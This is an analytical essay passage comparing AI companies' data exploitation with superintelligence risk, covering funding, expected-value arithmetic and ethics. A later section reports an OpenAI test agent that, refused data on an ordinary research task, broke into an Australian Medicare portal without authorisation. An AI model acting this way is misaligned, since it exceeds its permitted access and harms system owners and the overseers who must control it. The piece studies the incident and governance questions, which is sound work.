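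The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Their finding that messages about extinction work poorly is more credible because their own allies favour those messages.

The result also makes it less plausible that superintelligence is distracting the general public, since people are unlikely to abandon a concern they care about for a message they find unconvincing. Searches for "AI extinction" have remained very low, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, despite a small peak when AI executives and professors signed their statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. In a June 2025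 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Data rights campaigners probably lose more public attention to those issues than to superintelligence.

None of the 18 messages mentioned privacy or personal data, so the test can't show whether a message about data exploitation would have done better than one about extinction. It might not have, because data harms are often invisible to the people they affect, and the examples that move people most are about a job or a child.

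### Newsrooms, budgets and parliaments

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that officials and lobbyists have more influence over an issue when the public does not care strongly about it. Distraction could therefore be a serious problem inside governments even if most voters showed no sign of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

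Extinction reached political agendas in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where leaders took it up. At Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, three of the four discussions about risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, just as a climate summit gives less time to local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it doesn't show whether the British officials who organised the summit would otherwise have spent those months on data protection.

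The most detailed attempt to measure distraction is a 2023 review by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and has more sympathy with the people worried about extinction, compared policy, internet searches and charitable funding before and after that spring's warnings.

Biden's order dealt with privacy as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on privacy technology, deepfakes and workers' rights in the months after the warnings. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

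The search data are less reassuring. Grunewald used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects on critics and their organisations were close to zero. But interest in copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate effect, for every one-standard-deviation rise in searches about extinction. Copyright was the topic closest to data exploitation, because it covers what companies train on. Interest in it still rose overall, perhaps because authors had begun to sue AI companies. A model this simple can't rule out other causes of the estimated fall. Grunewald did not look at searches for privacy.

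The review also covered less than a year, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a slow shift of money towards superintelligence would not have shown up. Grunewald thought each piece of evidence was weak by itself but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. That seems right for 2023, but we can infer little from it about 2026, when the warnings were louder and came from the heads of the companies.

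Researchers do not appear to have published a good count of news stories, AI bills or grants that separates data harms from existential risk and runs to the end of 2026. The available evidence is a handful of events. In September 2026, as newspapers reported Coxon's resignation, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI over contractors reading chats. The next month a reporter tested how ChatGPT targets ads, and in December Ireland's regulator obtained promises about private messages. So scrutiny of data use continued. The White House accord is a better example for critics, since it deals with superintelligence and gives users no rights over their data. But nobody knows whether the same companies would have signed anything about data if superintelligence had never come up.

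A better study would use a sudden event unrelated to privacy, such as Coxon's resignation. Researchers could count each technology reporter's stories about data use in the months before and after the resignation, and see whether the number fell more than it did for reporters at outlets that barely covered it. They would also need to check which stories disappeared, because coverage of extinction risk might have replaced phone reviews instead of stories about data use.

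Some critics have changed their minds about the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it, both for individuals and for groups that try to influence policy. He thinks AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are reluctant to work together. His view carries some weight because he remains sceptical about superintelligence and has no reason to defend those who warn of it.

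### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

The dispute over motives intensified in September 2026. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Amodei and Altman both supported "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Prospect described the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself".

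Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of this criticism in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and he thinks companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI could end civilisation also suggests that it is capable enough to do everyday office work.

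Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to, so proof that Amodei means what he says would not refute him. Figures on sales or investment after each warning would be more useful, but he gives none. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings could have the opposite effect, leading politicians to hold hearings and pause data centres just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. It gives no figures either. Until the companies list their shares, there is no daily price to show how investors react.

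Serazio's own research counts slightly against him. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies pay to show AI organising book clubs and writing a child's fan letter, which suggests that they don't expect fear to sell subscriptions, though investors may respond differently.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to the accusation that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products look powerful, to distract from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with it (regulatory capture). He argues that all three versions are clearly false, partly because experts outside the companies are just as concerned. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were academics, and 72 per cent of all respondents wanted safety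 research to have higher priority.

This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry. Some of Alexander's other examples are weaker. Hinton, whom he counts as independent of the big AI companies, worked for Google until he left to speak out. Agreement among academics explains why a company might believe the warnings, but it doesn't explain why the company chooses to publicise them.

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is more specific. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI developers would cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI companies that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. The 2026 call to slow down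 looks much like a continuation of those ideas. In another policy essay, Amodei argues that governments are at least a year behind the technology and that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks already present.

So Amodei very probably believes what he says, but Anthropic's interests may still influence when and how he says it. He also has strong reasons not to give up a belief he has built a company around.

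The same test gives a less clear answer for Altman. In 2024 he complained that such fears drew attention from other risks, but in 2026 he supported a slowdown. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would be a good reason to change his mind. He may also have wanted to avoid looking more reckless than Anthropic before a stock market listing, and his public statements can't show which mattered more.

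### What would tell a warning from an advertisement

What people give up is a better guide to what they believe than what they say. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but few people would count on these to replace several million dollars.

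A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until its rivals agree, and a joint slowdown could even protect the leading companies from competitors who are catching up. A company would give much stronger evidence of sincerity if it delayed its own most profitable model without waiting for the others.

The details of the rules a company supports also matter. A limit on only the most capable systems would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first. An expensive licence for every developer would hurt small companies more, and the theory of regulatory capture predicts that large companies will support rules of that kind. If the companies sell shares to the public, their prospectuses will provide another check. A firm that tells voters its technology could kill everyone should repeat that warning in its prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit.

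None of these tests can show that a warning is accurate. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of how people inside AI companies think plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo adds that left-leaning critics mostly dismissed Coxon by reflex, which it considers too easy.

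### Critics with something to sell

People who play down superintelligence can have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and would probably suffer from strict limits on development. That doesn't make LeCun wrong, just as a stock market listing doesn't make Amodei wrong.

Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, calls extinction warnings a marketing move. The TechRadar article that reports his views also promotes Surfshark's subscriptions and lists their prices. By the standard that critics apply to Anthropic, the article is at least as much of a sales pitch.

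Kaciulis's figure of $2.19 billion in losses from deepfake fraud comes from Surfshark's own data, so it needs outside confirmation. It also measures harm from criminals' use of AI, not from AI companies' use of personal data. He suggests that language models may have reached their limit, but the article gives no evidence for this. Many researchers with no product to sell disagree with his claim that the threat from superintelligence is fictional.

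He is more convincing when he warns that people forget a company may have access to whatever they tell its chatbot. Surfshark's main product, a virtual private network, would do little about this. It hides a customer's internet address from the websites she visits, but OpenAI still receives everything she types into ChatGPT.

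## How to weigh a harm that is happening against a catastrophe that may not

Suppose a foundation can pay ten more people to investigate how AI companies use personal data, or to research how to keep people in control of superintelligent systems. One adviser points out that data exploitation is happening now, and another replies that a loss of control would be far worse. Even if both are right, the foundation still wouldn't know how to spend the money.

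Data exploitation by AI companies is already happening, but the harm may be small, or ten more people working on it may be unable to reduce it. A catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI could be far worse, but the case for working on it also depends on how likely it is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it. A large asteroid would do far more damage than a house fire, yet a town that spent its fire brigade's budget on preventing asteroid strikes would probably save fewer lives.

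The foundation needs to know how much damage each problem does, how likely that damage is, how much ten more people would help, how many people already work on the problem, and whether anyone can repair the damage. People usually argue about the expected loss, which is the amount of damage multiplied by its probability. The effect of ten more people is harder to estimate but matters just as much, because the foundation can't fund a solution to the whole problem.

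### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Data exploitation causes 10 units of harm a year for ten years, or 100 in total. One more unit of effort reduces that total by 0.5 per cent, which prevents 0.5 units of harm. A catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of harm, and the same effort reduces its probability by a thousandth, for example from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent.

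For a catastrophe with probability p, the expected saving is:

10,000 × p × 0.001 = 10p

Work on data saves 0.5 units. Work on preventing the catastrophe would save, on average, 0.1 units if the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, 0.5 if it is 5 per cent and 1 if it is 10 per cent. Someone should therefore choose data if they put the probability below 5 per cent, and preventing the catastrophe if they put it higher.

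If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the two problems have the same expected loss, 100 units each, but work on data still does five times as much good because data harm is easier to reduce. Multiplying size by probability doesn't account for that difference.

The result also depends heavily on how effective the work is assumed to be. The table shows how many units work on the catastrophe would save, for comparison with the 0.5 units saved by work on data exploitation.

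| Probability of catastrophe | Effort cuts it by 0.01% of itself | Effort cuts it by 0.1% of itself | Effort cuts it by 1% of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

If efforts to prevent the catastrophe are ten times as effective as first assumed, they take priority even when its chance is 1 per cent, but data exploitation takes priority even at 10 per cent if those efforts are a tenth as effective. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about priorities if only one of them thinks safety research works.

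The effect of working against data exploitation is uncertain too. A new employee at a regulator might stop a company from training on private messages, or might spend the year on complaints that lead nowhere. Several European regulators say they spend too much time on complaints, most of which they consider trivial or unfounded, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The law requires them to handle every complaint, which leaves less time for their own investigations.

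A low probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself make data exploitation the top priority. Thorstad points out that doubts about distant threats also strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health and climate change. A critic who uses expected value to dismiss worries about superintelligence should be willing to use it to compare data protection with other causes, such as malaria nets.

### Why coming first doesn't mean taking everything

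The example so far assumes linear returns, meaning that each unit of effort achieves as much as the one before. In that case, the foundation should give its whole budget to the problem where the first unit does the most good. But returns usually diminish. The first investigators take the clearest cases, and later ones work on cases that are harder to prove or affect fewer people.

A simple model assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount. If a problem already has x units of effort, one more adds about a/x, where a measures how effective effort is on that problem. In an invented example where the catastrophe has a 1 per cent probability, one more unit adds 0.5 if spent on data exploitation and 0.1 if spent on preventing the catastrophe.

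The best split is the one where the last unit does equal good on both problems, since otherwise moving a unit from one to the other would help. Data's share is then:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83 per cent

With 12 units to spend, the foundation would put 10 (83 per cent) towards work against data exploitation and 2 (17 per cent) towards work against the catastrophe. The last unit spent on each would save about 0.05. Data exploitation clearly comes first, but giving it all 12 units would be a mistake. If the probability of the catastrophe were 10 per cent, data exploitation would get 33 per cent of the units and the catastrophe 67 per cent.

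This conclusion depends partly on the choice of a logarithm, which makes the first bit of effort on any problem so valuable that every problem gets something, however implausible it is. A slightly different curve, ln(1 + x), avoids this. With the same numbers, a budget of up to 4 units goes entirely to data, and only larger budgets are split. So the argument for funding both is stronger for a whole society than for one person with a small amount to give.

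What other people spend also matters. If they have already put 10 units into reducing data exploitation and none into preventing the catastrophe, the next 2 should go to preventing the catastrophe, even if its probability is only 1 per cent.

Charitable funders face diminishing returns, because giving away much more money usually means accepting projects that do less good per dollar. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also supports global health, and in July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which picks health charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that Coefficient had lowered its minimum standard for grants that year from 2,000 times a benchmark to 1,000 times. This example doesn't show how quickly returns fall in AI safety.

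### What people spend on AI safety

The best public figures on AI safety funding cover philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks 13 funders, and its entries add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Most of this comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and training new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

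These totals are rough. Manifund, itself one of the 13 funders, calls many of its numbers best guesses and counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. It expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants. The 2026 prediction for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was $350 million in an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, calculated by doubling half a year's growth. In the November edition it is $200 million, which matches a target in Longview's old hiring materials.

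The 13 funders also don't include the Future of Life Institute, which Thorstad says has received more than $600 million. The list leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, so it isn't a total for the field.

About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. This estimate relies partly on guesses from organisations' websites and misses many university researchers. A tally of 954 safety papers in 2026 linked only 150 to the specialist organisations and funders it tracked, though a language model did the sorting. The staff estimate also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns mainly on present harms, so some of those counted are critics of the worry about superintelligence.

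### What people spend on data protection

The available figures for data protection come mostly from regulators. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent £106.4 million in the year to March 2026, up 16 per cent from £91.8 million the year before, according to its *Financial Report* (2026). Most of its income comes from fees that organisations pay for handling personal data.

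The ICO spent £79.6 million on staff. It gives no headcount, but at an average of £70,000 per employee, that would pay for about 1,100 people, as many as are estimated to work at AI safety organisations worldwide. However, the ICO oversees hospitals, shops and councils as well as AI companies, and it doesn't say how much of its budget goes on AI.

For the European Union, the European Commission gives only growth rates for the staff and budgets of data protection authorities. Between 2020 and 2024, staff numbers grew by more than 25 per cent in 14 countries, and budgets by more than 50 per cent in 13. Ireland's regulator had the biggest increase in staff, at 79 per cent. Yet only five authorities thought they had enough staff. Together, the EU's authorities receive over 100,000 complaints a year.

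| Group | Latest figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 funders of AI safety | $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Leaves out company and government spending |
| AI safety organisations | About 1,100 full-time staff in 2025 | Misses many university researchers |
| ICO | £106.4 million in 2025–26 | Covers all uses of data, with no figure for AI |
| EU data protection authorities | Staff up more than 25% in 14 countries, 2020–2024 | No total, and more than two years old |

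These figures exclude companies' own data protection officers and lawyers, so we can't tell which problem has more people working on it. It is clearer that money for AI safety is growing much faster. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the rise from $566 million to $1.85 billion would cut the value of an extra dollar to about a third of its 2025 level. The real fall could be smaller, because the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have given researchers better projects and stronger reasons to do them.

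More money may also do little if staff don't have time to spend it. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and the 13 funders have only about 140 people working on AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruitment posts tend to oversell the job, though, and by mid-October Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. European data regulators also struggle to hire technical experts because private companies can pay them more, so in both fields a skilled person may be worth more than the money to hire one.

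Funding for AI safety could grow much further. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion to give away, according to the technology site TNW. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, that would be $37 billion annually, though much of it would go to other causes. The amount depends on what AI companies are worth, so groups that scrutinise those companies could lose funding if their criticism lowered the companies' valuations.

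### Invented probabilities

The most obvious objection to the calculation is that nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. The middle half of answers in the AI Impacts survey ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. If the chance is somewhere in that range, and a unit of work removes between 0.01 and 1 per cent of it, then that work would save between 0.01 and 25 units in the example. The 0.5 saved by work on data falls well inside that range, so the calculation can't show which kind of work saves more.

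It may even be unclear whether safety research lowers or raises the risk of catastrophe, since it might make AI systems more reliable, helping companies sell them and build stronger ones sooner. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), discusses decisions like this, where there are good reasons to expect both helpful and harmful side effects and no clear way to weigh them. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that deep uncertainty about indirect effects undermines many of the usual rankings of good causes, at least for people who care about the very long run.

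Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the decision. A foundation that funds only data protection acts as if the catastrophe is unlikely or can't be prevented. It also has to guess how bad data harm is, since no market or survey establishes how harmful it is when a stranger reads someone's messages about a miscarriage. The calculation is most useful for finding the number that would change someone's mind. In this example, someone who can't choose between 1 and 10 per cent has a reason to split the money and fund better evidence.

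### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A second objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always name a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires people to accept such offers.

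One response is to ignore very small chances. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, which by his figures was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton also defends a cut-off, though a far lower one. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is much too large to ignore by either standard, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely events.

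The objection is stronger when applied to the effect of a single unit of effort. In the invented example, if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, one unit lowers it by one in 100,000, well below Buffon's cut-off. But a thousand units, each cutting the remaining chance by 0.1 per cent, would bring it down to about 0.37 per cent. Ignoring each unit would mean giving up that whole reduction, so a cut-off makes more sense for a programme of work than for each person's part in it.

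Cut-offs also cause problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask what happens when someone repeatedly trades one gamble for another with a slightly lower chance of a vastly bigger prize. If each trade keeps 99 per cent of the previous chance, each looks like a good deal, but after 1,000 trades the chance of winning is about one in 23,000. Someone who accepts every trade ends up a fanatic, holding a tiny chance of an enormous prize, while someone who stops must refuse a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to give up ranking gambles consistently. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives.

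The foundation doesn't have to solve this puzzle if it puts the harm from a catastrophe at 10,000 units, but it does at 10 billion, because the break-even probability then falls from 5 per cent to one in 20 million. Estimates that large usually count people who have not yet been born.

### People who don't exist yet

Philosophers disagree about whether future people should count. Thorstad notes several reasons someone could deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick doubt that creating happy people makes the world better, so a future without them would be no loss in that respect. David Benatar's work suggests another reason, which is that our descendants might suffer. These views would make extinction much less bad, but eight billion people alive today could still die, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths.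 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the benefits to people now alive.

Another way to give future people less weight is to discount later harms by a fixed percentage each year. At 3 per cent, a loss thirty years away counts for about 41 per cent of the same loss today. If the catastrophe in the example came thirty years from now, and the foundation also discounted the ten years of data harm, the break-even probability would rise from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

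Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people may be richer later and money can earn interest. Discounting lives just because they are in the future is harder to defend. At 3 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen argued against it in detail in 1992.

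Even someone who gives future people full weight may be overestimating the benefit of preventing extinction now. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), an earlier paper by the philosopher who criticises the power-seeking argument, starts from a simple model. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

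v × (1 − r) / r

Suppose every century has the same value and carries the same risk. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction then adds that fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is. Halving the risk adds only half a century's value, because later centuries would be just as dangerous. The benefit could be far greater if the danger falls permanently after a short risky period. Anyone who puts superintelligence first because trillions of future lives are at stake needs to explain why the danger would fall.

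### Fairness to people harmed now

Adding up harms and benefits can also be unfair to the people who suffer most. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man, Jones, receiving painful electric shocks from equipment at a television station. The staff can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should help Jones, however many viewers would be disappointed.

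On this view, Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail after an unchecked face-recognition match, has a strong claim to protection. But the principle offers little protection to people whose data harms are mild. If small annoyances to millions can't outweigh one man's pain, then slight discomfort about targeted ads can't outweigh somebody's death, even when hundreds of millions of people feel it.

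Extinction would kill each of its victims, so their complaints would be as serious as any, but the chance that it will not happen weakens them. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that work for the far future typically improves each future person's prospects by only a tiny amount, which may give them a weaker claim than someone who needs help now. Critics of discounting complaints by probability reply that it can favour one known victim over a much larger number of people who will certainly suffer, merely because nobody knows yet who they are.

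Fairness also affects who should pay. If a company wrongs someone, that person has a claim against it, no matter how a foundation uses its spare money. A judge shouldn't dismiss the case because researchers could achieve more by studying superintelligence.

### Damage that nobody can undo

A foundation that is unsure about both problems could wait for better evidence. In the invented example, waiting five years allows 50 units of data harm, but governments can still stop the practice afterwards and compensate some victims. If the catastrophe happens in that time, there is no later chance to act. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more, avoiding an irreversible step has extra value because it keeps their options open. This is a reason to spend more on preventing extinction than its expected loss alone would justify, provided the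 work can keep those options open.

Some data harm is permanent too. After a leak, a woman can't change her face the way she can change her password, and she can't recall every copy of her chats. Data harm may also last longer than the ten years the example assumes. If it continued at 10 units a year for fifty years, and each unit of effort still cut it by 0.5 per cent, each unit of effort would prevent 2.5 units of harm. The break-even probability of catastrophe would then rise from 5 to 25 per cent.

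Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with a gradual path to existential catastrophe, in which surveillance, manipulation, lost trust and economic disruption could weaken a society until a further shock makes it collapse. If she is right, reducing data exploitation also lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the example is wrong to treat the two as separate. Nobody has measured how large this added benefit is, and many societies have survived serious surveillance without collapsing.

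William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries about lock-in, where a group uses advanced AI to make its values or rule last indefinitely. Detailed records of what people ask, fear and believe would help such a group find its opponents. The foundation would then have to count those records as both a privacy harm and a contribution to existential risk, even if no AI system escaped human control.

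## Where the two worries share a remedy and where they conflict

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. The case bears on both worries because OpenAI failed to control the agent and the agent took information it had no right to. In October, US security agencies published definitions that separate these two aspects. They define a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a computer system, and a "control incident" as one in which an AI system causes trouble by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that one event can be both.

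### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

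Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in UTC) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
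| 11 September | Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the total at 84 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting it. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations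 worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more.

OpenAI said in its September email that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent viewed. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

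For people who worry about losing control of AI, the important fact is that nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. It was working on an ordinary research question and attacked the server when it couldn't get the answer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". However, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

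People who worry about data can point out that the agent took little. The files contained aggregate health statistics that have since become public. By contrast, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists ordinary breaches that exposed the data of 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank in 2022 and 12.9 million people whose prescriptions went through MediSecure. The delay in telling the government supports their concern better than the files do, because OpenAI alone decided when to disclose the breach. But the breach isn't a good example of data exploitation, since OpenAI did not set out to collect these files or profit from them.

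The harm was small largely because the portal held totals rather than patients' records. Services Australia has information on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Keeping personal records off public-facing servers, a long-standing data protection measure, limited the damage from a new kind of failure.

### The human frailty argument

Joseph Jones's claim that AI's owners threaten humanity, while AI doesn't, suggests that the two worries have the same cure. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and set it out in steps, which can be shortened to four:

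1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, greedy, badly informed or malicious.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

The Medicare case supports this argument in several ways. OpenAI ran the agent without its usual safeguards and didn't notice the break-in. The government relied on a dated portal, and its systems didn't detect the intrusion. Australia had also dropped plans for ten mandatory AI rules in 2025, according to the Canberra news site Region (2026). Better management at any of these points would have helped against either a rogue agent or a data thief.

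Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people and institutions behaved better, but they reject the conclusion that attention should therefore shift from superintelligence to human failings. Working out which failings matter most may itself require research on superintelligence. They also doubt that human frailty is behind every such risk, since several research groups might each act responsibly and still publish results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could call that a failure to coordinate, but if every bad outcome counts as human frailty, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

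Some failures may also happen despite good governance, because people can't become careful enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong. People learn from such mistakes with most technologies, but they may get only one chance with superintelligence.

By October OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during training, and it reported another Australian hack, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had become much faster at reporting, but an agent had still broken in. Though this is a small test, it shows that catching a misbehaving agent quickly is easier than building one that behaves. It doesn't show that careful companies will keep failing, because the precautions were new and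 may improve.

### Two gradual routes to catastrophe

The two worries are more closely connected in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of a gradual path to catastrophe, which she calls accumulative existential risk. In her scenario, the harms that weaken society, such as surveillance and lost trust, can make one another worse. For instance, a government that can't stop AI-driven fraud might monitor everyone's messages, and people who distrust the monitoring might then ignore official warnings in an emergency.

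Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four co-authors describe a different process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, voters and workers lose much of their bargaining power, even if no AI system disobeys its owner. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to care what wage earners think. It may then change the law in ways that make people even less necessary. The process could end in existential catastrophe, with humanity permanently unable to direct its own future.

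Data protection would do more about Kasirzadeh's scenario than about the one Kulveit and his co-authors describe. Surveillance is one of the causes in her scenario, whereas people could lose their economic importance even with perfect privacy. One objection to both accounts is that people can respond along the way, by voting for new taxes or banning a harmful use of AI. AI systems that reliably follow instructions could also help them notice what they are losing. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that competition makes it hard to hold back, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

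### From collected data to lost public control

A more specific version of the argument starts with AI companies' records of their users and ends with a public that can't control its institutions. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A few companies hold intimate records of hundreds of millions of people | Strong |
| The records make the companies richer and their AI better | Good for advertising, weak for AI quality |
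| The companies turn this into political influence | Good for money, weak for personal records |
| Governments hand important decisions to automated systems | Good for individual agencies |
| The public can't take those decisions back | None for a whole country |

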